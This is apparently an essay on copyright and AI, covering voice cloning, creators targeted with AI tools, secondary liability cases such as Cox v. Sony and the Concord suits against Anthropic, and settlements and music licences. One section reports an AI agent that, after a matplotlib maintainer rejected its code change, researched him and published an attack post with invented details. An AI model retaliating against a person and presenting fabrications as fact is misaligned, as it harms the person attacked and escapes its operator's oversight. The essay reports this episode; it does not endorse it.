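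The exception is a model trained on one person's recordings in order to sell that person's voice. The copying was necessary to make the clone, and the clone takes work from the person copied. A judge could reasonably weigh those lost jobs against the developer, for much the same reasons as when a model is fine-tuned on one novelist's books to imitate that novelist. Still, calling the jobs part of the market for the old recordings would be a stretch. Lehrman's contract and publicity claims cover what he actually lost, without requiring a court to decide what a recording's market includes.

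Leaving impersonation to these other laws therefore seems right for most cases, but the gaps are considerable. A creator's protection depends on where they live, and sometimes on how famous they are. Removal is also harder to get, because federal law gives copyright owners a standard procedure for having infringing material taken off websites but has no general equivalent for names and voices. When an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve" in April 2023, with cloned vocals resembling Drake and The Weeknd, Universal reportedly got it off YouTube because the track contained a copied snippet of a real recording. Without the snippet, Universal would have had to rely on YouTube's goodwill or a state-law claim.

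## Attacks on the people whose work trained the model

Targeting means using a model to attack someone whose work helped train it. It is more personal than selling a machine-written book under a novelist's name, which is usually done to get her readers' money. Sometimes the attack depends on the victim's own work. For example, a model trained on a cartoonist's comics can draw new ones that look like hers, with slogans she would never write. Other attacks need only a fluent model and a name, so a model trained without the victim's work would do just as well. The developer's copying contributes to the harm only if the attack depends on the work. Few cases are documented, and none clearly shows that training on someone's work gave an attacker the means to hurt that person.

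### Comics altered into neo-Nazi propaganda

Sarah Andersen, who is suing Stability AI and other companies over their image generators, was the target of such a campaign before these generators existed. In late 2016, users of the anonymous forum 4chan began editing her *Sarah's Scribbles* comics to promote genocide and deny the Holocaust. Andersen's *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (2022) recounts what followed. Most of the edits were crude, but a few fooled people, and someone appeared to have made a font out of her handwriting. She received outraged messages, had to make her views clear to her publisher, and changed her phone number after late-night calls.

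The harassers did all this by hand. Andersen thinks this saved her career, because each image took them time and effort, which let her stay ahead. In October 2022 a fan sent her a picture that an image generator had made from a prompt containing her name. She tried several generators and found they could reproduce the black fringe, wide eyes and striped shirt of her main character. She thought none could yet threaten her career, but she expected them to improve and feared what malicious users would do with them.

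Her essay therefore documents both harassment and AI imitation, but no case of someone using AI to harass her. Her fear is reasonable, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of someone using a generator to make hateful or sexual pictures in a named artist's style. The link to training is stronger here than in the cases below. Andersen searched the dataset behind Stable Diffusion and found enough of her comics to fill her screen. It is an inference that the generators could draw her character because of those comics, but it is hard to see how else her name could produce the striped shirt.

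AI could also weaken Andersen's legal position. One of the edited comics kept her drawings and changed only the words, so she had grounds to demand its removal under copyright law. A generator might instead produce a new drawing that copies no particular comic. She would then have to argue that it copied her character, because copyright does not protect her style.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

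In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands any new code, and because he had set that task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

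Shambaugh described the episode in a series of posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. According to the first post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the agent attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, called it discrimination, and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), records that the agent looked up Shambaugh's contributions on GitHub, which hosts the project, and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind. It then accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted his 25 per cent speed-up and he had refused the agent's 36 per cent one.

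The agent used Shambaugh's work in its attack, but it fetched that material from the public web on the day. Language models have very probably trained on Matplotlib's code, which is public, and that may have helped the agent write the change it proposed, but neither point is established. The operator reported switching between models from several companies, so outsiders can't tell which one wrote the attack. A model trained without any of Shambaugh's code could most likely have written the same post from the same search results.

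The operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, which told it to have strong opinions, never "stand down" and not be an "asshole". Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. His estimates are based partly on an account nobody can check. The programmer Simon Willison thought an agent of this type might well do such a thing unprompted, but added that its operator could easily have prompted it (Willison, 2026). *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, argues that everything happened too fast for human oversight to intervene.

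Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. This suggests that a machine-written attack can persuade people who read only the attack. The estimate covers only those comments, so it provides little evidence about lasting damage to his reputation. The news site Ars Technica later ran a story containing quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, then withdrew it.

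### Public code and the flaws in it

AI developers train models on a great deal of the code that open-source maintainers publish. Models that can write code can also find mistakes in it, including some that let attackers break into computers. A maintainer could fairly complain that they helped build a tool that strangers can use against their project.

The most prominent test so far involved PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70 per cent of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif had found one of them in August with the help of an OpenAI model, during an audit OpenAI funded. Google's security team Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models.

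Defenders still had to rush despite their lead. European and British agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites went offline before the fixes were ready. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the release.

Even so, AI probably did PHP's users more good than harm. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) describes the weakness as longstanding, so anyone could have found it, with or without a model. Constantin reports that Calif used only models available to the general public, which attackers could also have used. Defenders found it first this time partly because a company paid experts to look.

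Many projects have no such help. The PHP Foundation (2026), which supports the language's development, reported in May that maintainers were receiving far more reports of security flaws, many of them careless AI output that wasted their time and buried the real problems. Even good reports take a lot of work to handle. In the first week of Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme behind the PHP audit, engineers found hundreds of bugs in open-source software and filed fixes or reports with 19 projects (Trail of Bits, 2026, *Introducing Patch the Planet*). According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check the findings before passing them on. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures maintainers that a private report is not a breach and gives them a head start, but that is true only when a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first.

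PHP's source code is public and was very likely in these models' training data, though the companies' accounts of the audit do not confirm it. Keeping it out would probably have protected PHP very little, because the auditors had the code in front of them and a model can look for mistakes in a program it has never seen. Calif thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model did. The model's skill comes from public code in general, to which any one maintainer has contributed very little.

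This example also fits the definition of targeting only loosely. The attackers' victims are the people who run websites, though the maintainers have to make emergency repairs and may be blamed. Many maintainers would also have a weaker copyright claim over training than a novelist has, because open-source licences usually let anyone copy the code on conditions such as crediting its authors.

### Death threats and loss of control

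In 2011 Cindy Lee Garcia was paid $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. The producer dubbed over her two lines and put her five-second performance into *Innocence of Muslims*, an attack on the Prophet Muhammad. After the trailer appeared on YouTube, an Egyptian cleric called for the killing of everyone involved, and she received death threats. Google refused to remove the film, and Garcia asked a federal court to order its removal, claiming that she owned the copyright in her performance.

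In *Garcia v. Google*, a divided panel of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for the actor, Garcia, in 2014, but a larger panel of the same court overturned that ruling in 2015. The majority doubted that an actor owns a separate copyright in a few seconds of someone else's film. It also held that Garcia had to show harm to her interests as an author, and that even grave danger did not qualify. It found the threats "untethered from" and incompatible with copyright, citing earlier rulings that copyright does not exist to protect privacy and that authors cannot recover damages for emotional distress. In one of those rulings, a judge refused the wrestler Hulk Hogan's request to use copyright to stop a website from showing a sex tape of him.

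The Ninth Circuit was deciding whether to order the film's removal, not whether a copy was fair use. But its reasoning also applies to fair use, because the fourth factor concerns the market for a work or the work's value. A judge deciding whether training on Andersen's comics was fair use would probably give no weight to the late-night calls. Lost book sales would come closer to counting, but the Supreme Court's 2 Live Crew decision limits the relevant harm to sales lost because buyers take the copy as a substitute. That excludes sales lost because readers mistake her for a neo-Nazi.

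Creators have two possible arguments. First, the majority in *Garcia* left open that a court might consider wider consequences when the copyright claim is strong, and Andersen's claim to her own drawings is far stronger than Garcia's claim to her performance. Second, a creator could appeal to copyright's purpose of encouraging new work. Andersen writes that for years after the campaign, she thought about how people might twist her comics as she drew them. If enough artists publish less, or publish differently, because they expect abuse, the public loses work that copyright exists to encourage. No court has yet adopted this argument in an AI case, and it would still require proof that training made the abuse possible.

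The music publishers suing Anthropic made a milder version of the reputational argument. They said that training on their lyrics took away their control of the songs, denied songwriters credit, and led Claude to mix lyrics with other text in ways no songwriter would have licensed. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee found that these complaints were largely about Claude's outputs, which a separate agreement between the parties already covered (quoted in Sookman 2025, a Canadian copyright lawyer's blog). The publishers' witnesses called unlicensed training damaging but did not explain how it had hurt anyone's reputation. Lee added that every infringement involves some loss of control, so if that loss were enough, every copyright owner would be entitled to an injunction.

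This was an early ruling on the evidence, and in the extracts Sookman gives, Lee called it an open question whether such training is fair use. Her reasoning makes it hard to see how training could harm a reputation until someone sees an output, though she did not rule out the possibility.

### Defamation, harassment and intimate images

The Ninth Circuit said Garcia might have brought other claims, including defamation and right of publicity, but did not say whether she would win. Defamation law suits many attacks of this kind because it covers false statements of fact that damage a person's reputation, whoever or whatever drafted them, if someone responsible for publishing them was at fault. A journalist would have a strong case over a racist essay passed off as their leaked draft. Shambaugh would have a harder case, because calling a maintainer insecure is probably opinion, which the law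 protects, though the invented details might count as false statements of fact. He would also have to identify the operator and prove that the operator was at least careless.

Harassment and stalking laws usually require repeated conduct or a threat, so they fit the campaign against Andersen better than they fit a single blog post. They would apply whether the harasser used an image generator or a drawing program. Laws against publishing intimate images without consent, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, cover realistic AI fakes of identifiable people. They would help a novelist whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, but not an artist whose style someone has imitated in pornography, because the picture does not depict the artist.

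These laws don't require the victim to own a copyright or to show that a model learned from their work, but they are not always easy to use. Before turning to copyright, Garcia sued Google in a California court for invasion of privacy and misuse of her likeness. The judge refused an emergency order because she had not shown that she was likely to win, and she dropped the case.

### Moral rights in Europe

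The Ninth Circuit also noted that Garcia lacked the "moral rights" that authors have in many European countries. One of these, the right of integrity, lets authors object to distortions of their work that would harm their honour or reputation. The Berne Convention requires its members to protect this right, and authors keep it even after selling the copyright. The United States joined the convention on the view that its existing laws, including defamation law, were enough. Its only federal moral rights statute, passed in 1990, covers a narrow class of visual art, such as paintings and drawings that exist in a single copy or a small signed edition, and does not cover Andersen's published comics.

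Under European copyright law, courts can also consider a hateful message directly. In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014), a politician from a Belgian far-right party had handed out calendars whose cover adapted a well-known comic book to carry an anti-immigrant message, and he claimed the parody exception. The European Union's Court of Justice held that if the drawing was discriminatory, the comic's owners had a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated with it. It left the Belgian courts to weigh that interest against the politician's freedom of expression. Andersen's edited comics are a close parallel, and a European judge could consider harm that an American judge would probably ignore.

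The right of integrity protects particular works, however, so it would do much less about a new picture that only imitates Andersen's style. It also gives no obvious claim over training, since making private copies does not present a distorted work to anyone. It matters most when a model reproduces a recognisable work in altered form. An author could still object to such a reproduction even if the publisher owns the copyright and has licensed the book for training.

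## Who is liable for what users do with a model

The person who uses a model to copy or attack a creator's work may be anonymous, penniless or in another country, so the creator would often rather sue the developer. Copyright law sometimes allows this, depending on who made the infringing copy and on what the developer intended, controlled or earned.

### One request for a song's lyrics

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the words of a recent pop song, and it prints them in full without the music publisher's permission. The publisher could accuse the developer of direct, contributory or vicarious infringement.

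Direct infringement means making the unauthorised copy oneself, whether or not one meant to break the law. In this example, the direct infringer could be the user who asked for the text or the company whose computers produced it. American courts look for the person whose own act caused the copy, a requirement that lawyers call volitional conduct. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a cable company's customers made the recordings they stored on its central computers, because the system automatically carried out their commands.

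Developers can say the same of a chatbot, but the comparison is imperfect. The cable customer chose a programme and got a recording of it, whereas a chatbot's user may know only a song's title and get the lyrics from a model that the developer trained on them.

Contributory infringement means intentionally encouraging or helping someone else to infringe. If the user is the direct infringer, a developer that advertised its chatbot as a free replacement for lyrics websites might be liable for contributory infringement. Vicarious infringement means profiting directly from someone else's infringement while having the right and ability to stop it, even without knowing about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of a venue owner liable for infringing performances held there. A developer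 might be similarly liable if it earned money from requests for lyrics and could have blocked them.

Contributory and vicarious infringement are forms of secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for an infringement that someone else commits. Both therefore require a direct infringer. If the user's copy was fair use, the developer is not liable for it on either ground.

### *Cox v. Sony*

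Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox Communications in 2018 because it had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading pirated music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the vicarious liability claim because subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee whatever they did online. It upheld the contributory infringement claim because Cox kept serving people it knew were infringing.

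On 25 March 2026 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the internet provider Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is tailored to infringement because it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the opinion adds that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient".

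Both routes come from older cases. In 1984 the US Supreme Court protected the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company that had marketed its software to users of the music-piracy service Napster.

A general chatbot writes letters and computer code as well as lyrics, so it isn't tailored to infringement. A developer also isn't liable for contributory infringement merely because it knows that some users will extract lyrics. Even a warning about a particular user would probably not be enough, since Cox had received many such warnings. The developer would be more likely to be liable if it promoted its product by showing how well it reproduced famous songs or films.

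The ruling leaves two other claims open. It doesn't settle whether a developer is a direct infringer, because Cox carried data between its subscribers and other people's computers, whereas a developer copies the works itself and runs the model that writes them out. It also doesn't settle the vicarious claim, which the Supreme Court declined to review. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning on that claim would help a developer that charges a flat monthly subscription more than one whose business customers pay for each request.

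Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers would have little reason left to follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects online services from secondary liability if they meet conditions such as cutting off repeat infringers. Websites that store users' files must respond to takedown notices to get this protection, and authors rely on those notices to get pirated books removed. These sites may still fear liability for the copies they store, so the ruling probably weakens their incentive to comply less than it weakens Cox's.

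### The first *Concord* suit

The music publishers suing Anthropic over lyrics have changed their theory of liability as the law has changed. Their first complaint accused Anthropic of infringing directly or, alternatively, of being liable for its users' infringement. In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed the contributory and vicarious claims but allowed the publishers to try again. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, she found that they had not identified specific infringements by users or shown that Anthropic knew of any. She accepted that they had adequately alleged a direct financial benefit to Anthropic.

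The publishers then cited Anthropic's safeguards as evidence of its knowledge, alleging that its filters detected users' requests for lyrics and notified the company each time. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reported that Lee let both claims proceed on 6 October 2025. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, Anthropic knew of specific infringements. She also found it plausible that Anthropic profited, since the publishers alleged that it was paid whenever users requested lyrics and again when Claude supplied them.

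*Cox* made knowledge of this kind insufficient less than six months later. In April 2026 the publishers asked to drop both claims with prejudice, meaning they could not bring them again, according to a scheduling order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). *Cox* is the most likely reason they gave up the contributory claim, but it did not affect vicarious liability. The publishers may not have wanted to argue that Anthropic made the copies and, as a fallback, that its users did.

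Anthropic now argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). If Judge Lee agrees, the publishers lose their claim over the outputs, because they no longer have a secondary claim.

According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers reply that Anthropic's guardrails show that it controls what Claude writes and so acts with volition. This seems a weak argument for direct liability. A copy shop doesn't make its customers' copies just because it can turn customers away. The ability to stop an infringement is part of the test for vicarious liability, a claim the publishers have given up. Treating filters as proof of direct infringement would also give developers a reason not to install them.

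A better argument for the publishers is that Anthropic supplied the words. They say it trained Claude on the lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). If they can prove this, Anthropic looks less like the owner of a photocopier and more like a shop assistant who fetches sheet music and copies it for a customer. Anthropic answers that it collected the lyrics incidentally, along with other text from the web.

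The publishers complain of exact copies of their lyrics, distorted versions of them, and new lyrics that Claude wrote as substitutes. Anthropic could be liable for the exact copies and perhaps for the distorted versions, but new lyrics that take no protected expression don't infringe copyright, regardless of who caused them. At a hearing in autumn 2026, the judge complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. By late November, no ruling had been reported on who causes the outputs.

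### The second *Concord* suit

In January 2026 the same publishers filed a separate suit against Anthropic and two of its founders, Ben Mann and chief executive Dario Amodei, alleging that they used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download pirated books of lyrics and sheet music (PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026)). The suit covers 20,517 works, compared with 499 songs in the first. The Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so the total could reach about $3.1 billion, compared with about $75 million in the first suit.

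Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the part of the claim based on Claude's outputs, because the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the works. It did not ask the court to dismiss the claim over downloading. Amodei asked the court to dismiss the direct claim against him, arguing that the complaint described no copying by him personally. The publishers answered that a chief executive who directs the copying is directly liable for it (PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026)).

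In November the judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had not challenged the downloading claim, so that claim presumably continues. Even with evidence of piracy, a plaintiff who complains about outputs must still show an infringing output. A third suit, by the music company BMG, raises a similar problem for newer models. Anthropic has asked Judge Lee to dismiss BMG's claim over those models' outputs, and the hearing is set for 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

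### *New York Times v. Microsoft* and the studios against Midjourney

The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, partly over ChatGPT's reproduction of its articles. In April 2025, nine days after Judge Lee first dismissed the publishers' secondary claims, Judge Stein allowed the newspaper's contributory infringement claim to proceed. He thought it plausible that users had infringed and that the companies knew or had reason to know about it, given the many well-publicised examples of ChatGPT repeating the newspaper's text.

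Stein applied the test that lower courts used before *Cox*, under which a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. His ruling is now of little use to the newspaper unless it can show that OpenAI and Microsoft encouraged users to extract articles. The newspaper's direct infringement claims don't depend on that test.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. They allege that users who ask for characters such as Darth Vader or Shrek get recognisable pictures of them, and they claim both direct and secondary infringement. Midjourney has since relied on *Cox* to try to narrow the case. In August 2026 the studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

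No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Midjourney directly infringes copyright when a user asks for a picture of Darth Vader. The parties were still exchanging evidence in the autumn. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September a judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models. Midjourney will find it hardest to blame users for the pictures it chose to display on its own site.

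### When three parties share the work

In the lyrics example, one company trained the model and ran it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of books, including Bartz's, and publishes the weights. A second party buys all her novels and fine-tunes the model on them, which may cost less than $100. A third party uses the fine-tuned model to write a thriller in her style, with its own plot and characters, and sells it under a name other than hers.

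| | What it copied from Bartz | What it earns from the thriller | What she could sue over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Her novels, for the original training | Probably nothing directly | The training copies, if they were not fair use |
| Fine-tuner | Her novels again, for fine-tuning | Perhaps a fee from the seller | The fine-tuning copies, if they were not fair use |
| Seller | Nothing | The proceeds of each sale | Nothing |

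The seller earns most of the money but has not infringed anyone's copyright, so neither the fine-tuner nor the developer can be secondarily liable for infringement by the seller. Bartz would have to sue over the earlier copying and persuade a judge that the seller's profits resulted from it.

Her case is stronger against the fine-tuner, who copied her books in particular, apparently to imitate her. But the fine-tuner may be a hobbyist who gave the model away. The developer is easier to find and has more money, but its connection with the thriller is weaker. Even if the fine-tuning infringed, *Cox* would probably protect the developer from contributory liability, because people fine-tune released models for many lawful purposes. Vicarious liability is no easier to establish, since the developer can't supervise what people do with weights they have downloaded and may earn nothing from them.

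If the thriller repeated pages of *The Herd*, however, the seller would be a direct infringer, even without knowing where the text came from. The fine-tuner might be liable for contributory infringement if it had advertised the model as a way to get Bartz's books for free. If the original weights already contained those pages, the developer might itself have distributed a copy of them.

A developer that runs its model as a service can refuse requests and remove users, and the publishers suing Anthropic use that control as evidence against the company. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control and is much less exposed to claims about what users do. But publishing the weights may harm creators more, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Creators might then rely on the Google Books ruling's exception for careless copyists, which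 could cover a developer that released weights it knew contained whole novels.

### What is left for the fourth factor

The Justice Department argues that judges should ignore outputs when they decide whether training was fair, because a copyright owner can sue separately over any output that infringes. This argument is more persuasive if the owner can sue the developer. If Anthropic is right that only users cause the outputs, the owner would have to find and sue users one at a time, and some users would have fair-use defences. American record companies sued thousands of individual file-sharers in the 2000s, then largely stopped in 2008.

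Developers could therefore win both the argument that outputs don't count against training and the argument that developers aren't liable for outputs. These positions are consistent because the user remains liable, but together they would leave most copyright owners with no practical remedy. The harm could then weigh against the developer mainly under the fourth fair use factor.

A court that considers what users do with a model when deciding whether the developer's copying was fair use does not make the developer liable for its users' infringement. Developers can object that this lets owners evade *Cox* by holding a toolmaker responsible for its users' conduct. But Cox had copied nothing and needed no fair-use defence, whereas a developer has copied the works and is asking the court to excuse that copying.

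The fourth fair use factor is an imprecise substitute for liability over outputs. A publisher that won a claim over outputs would collect damages only for the songs Claude had reproduced. But if the same outputs defeated Anthropic's fair use defense for training, Anthropic could owe damages for songs that no user had requested.

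## What settlements and licences pay for and forbid

A contract can deal with harms that copyright law doesn't cover. A record company can forbid a developer to clone its singers' voices, and a publisher can charge for summaries that copy only facts. The parties can also settle a claim before any court has decided whether it is valid. The largest agreement so far, between Anthropic and the owners of nearly half a million books, pays for past copying and leaves almost everything users do with the models to future lawsuits.

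### What Anthropic paid for

In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, which left the authors to go to trial only on their claim that Anthropic had built a library of pirated copies. He then let Bartz and two other plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in registered books that the company had downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror.

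A copyright owner who registered in time can claim statutory damages, which are set by law and don't depend on proof of loss. They normally run from $750 a work up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. Anthropic had won on training but still faced a verdict that could have ruined it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* multiplies the $750 and $150,000 figures by the 482,460 books on the final settlement list and gets a range from about $360 million to $72 billion.

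The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the deal on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She thought the sum substantial because the authors could have lost at trial or on appeal and received nothing.

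The settlement pays the same amount for every book on the list, whether the book sold a million copies or two hundred. It pays as much for a book that Anthropic downloaded and never used for training as for one it used heavily, and it pays nothing for a book that Anthropic bought and scanned without also downloading. The payment was not designed to measure lost sales and therefore doesn't show how many sales an author lost.

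Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) repeats the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that this leaves $3,127 per claimed book after lawyers' fees and costs, before interest. Authors and publishers of trade books split the money equally by default if the publishing contract is still in force. An author who has recovered the rights keeps all of it, and the owners of educational books divide it according to their contracts. If Bartz's publisher still holds the rights to *The Herd*, her half would be roughly $1,560. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, can expect about $21 million.

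The equal split angered many writers, who thought they had borne most of the harm. Publishers can answer that the class consists of copyright owners and that many publishing contracts already split the proceeds of infringement suits equally. Both sides are right, because the settlement compensates for copyright infringement, and a book's author may own only part of the copyright.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026. They cover about 70 per cent of each award, and the rest will follow Anthropic's final instalment, due by September 2027. Three appeals had been filed by early September. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees, and the third came from a class member who objected, among other things, to the exclusion of unregistered books.

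Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It may keep its scans of printed books, which include *The Herd*. The company states in the agreement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. If so, destroying the files has no effect on the released Claude models.

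### What the authors gave up

Under the agreement, the authors surrender more than the piracy claim that led to the payment. They give up claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books, expressly including use for training and developing AI products. Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on scanning and training, but the authors could have appealed. By settling, they lost the chance to have the Ninth Circuit reverse those rulings for these books.

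The release does not cover anything Anthropic did with the books after 25 August 2025, and the parties wrote that the settlement is not a licence to download, scan or train in future. They also excluded every claim based on a model's outputs. Alsup confirmed at the preliminary stage that this exclusion covers past outputs as well as future ones, so an author keeps a claim over an infringing passage that Claude produced in 2024.

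The release protects only Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their staff. It also covers claims the authors didn't know they had, so Bartz could not reopen the matter if she later learned that Anthropic had used her novel in some unexpected way before the cut-off.

If *The Herd* is on the list, as it presumably is, she could still sue:

1. Anthropic, if Claude reproduces passages of the novel or retells it closely enough to infringe, whatever the date.
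2. Anthropic, for copying the novel after 25 August 2025, including copying it to train a new model. She would have to persuade a judge to reject Alsup's view of fair use, which doesn't bind other judges.
3. Anthropic, over any book of hers that is not on the list.
4. Anyone else, such as another developer that trained on the novel, a person who fine-tuned a model on it, or a seller who put her name on a machine-written thriller.

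These rights protect against some harms better than others. Bartz can sue over an output that infringes her copyright, but not over a generated thriller that competes with hers and copies nothing. On Judge Chhabria's theory, that thriller's effect on her sales could count only in a suit over the training, and she has given up her right to bring one over models Anthropic trained before the cut-off. If the Ninth Circuit adopted his theory next year, she could not use it against those models, although the settlement paid her nothing for market dilution or for imitation of her style.

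The loss is smaller than it seems, because developers replace their models often, and the release does not protect Anthropic when it makes new copies of *The Herd* to train a new model. Alsup had also rejected the dilution theory in her own case, so she gave up only the chance of winning on appeal.

Some class members wanted the settlement to deal with later harm directly, through a licensing scheme, credit to sources in Claude's answers, an end to training on scanned books, and deletion of the models. Martínez-Olguín refused because these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Another objector complained that the release covered only the past. Martínez-Olguín answered that a narrow release is good for the class, whose members keep the right to sue. In 2011 a judge rejected a proposed settlement over Google's book scanning partly because it would have released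 future claims.

Copyright owners who wanted to keep their right to sue could opt out. Only 350 valid requests arrived on time, covering 1,802 books, and Writer Beware reports that 100 of the authors and publishers who opted out have since sued.

### The lyric filters

The music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics made nearly the opposite bargain. They asked Judge Lee for two interim orders, one to keep Claude from printing their lyrics and one to keep Anthropic from training new models on them. The sides settled the first request in the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Lee signed on 2 January 2025. She refused the second that March.

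This agreement involved no payment, and Anthropic admitted nothing. Anthropic promised to keep its existing filters and to apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change the filters as long as they don't become materially less effective. While the lawsuit lasts, the publishers can report lyrics that get through the filters, whether Claude has copied them exactly or produced an infringing adaptation. Anthropic then has to investigate and reply in writing, saying either when and how it will fix the problem or that it won't. The publishers can ask the judge to step in at any point.

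The agreement's weakness is that it sets no figure for how often the filters must work, so the standard is however well they worked at the end of 2024. The agreement is still useful to the publishers, because Anthropic could otherwise have switched the filters off at any time. Anthropic had already built the filters, so it gave up little by agreeing.

This is the clearest example of a deal that covers only downstream harm, and it lends some support to treating training and outputs separately. Two companies in the middle of a lawsuit agreed to restrict what a model outputs without agreeing about how it was trained. But a lyric filter can't catch a new song that takes jobs from the publishers' songwriters without copying their words, so the publishers still depend on the training claim to address that harm.

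### Songs that stay in the service and songs that leave

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued two AI music generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Both services make complete songs, with vocals, from a typed request. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio on 19 November and with Suno a few days later. Each settlement came with a licence.

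The companies have announced the deals but have not published the contracts. None has disclosed the price or which artists have agreed to take part. The announcements cover control over whose work is used to train the model, whose voice appears in its output, and where the finished song can be distributed.

Universal's artists can choose whether to join its deal with Udio. Those who do are paid both for training and for the songs users make from their work, according to Electronic Groove. Users can swap one singer's voice for another's only if the singer has agreed. Warner's deal with Udio covers songwriting as well as recordings (Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*). Warner announced that only the voices and compositions of artists who agree would be available.

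Warner and Suno announced that artists and songwriters would control whether and how new AI music uses their names, voices, likenesses and compositions. Artists seem to have less individual control over training. Warner picked the recordings for Suno's new models, and artists can opt in to future products, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026). Suno shares revenue with the labels, which decide how to divide it among their artists. A session guitarist on a Warner recording may have had no say in the training and may receive none of the money.

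The deals differ most over downloads. During the transition, Udio let users make and play songs on its service but not download them, and it added filters and fingerprinting, which helps software recognise a recording (Universal Music Group and Udio). The replacement that the two companies planned for 2026 would also keep users' songs on the platform. The terms Suno announced with Warner are looser. People on the free plan can play and share their songs but not download them, while paying users get a monthly download allowance and can buy more.

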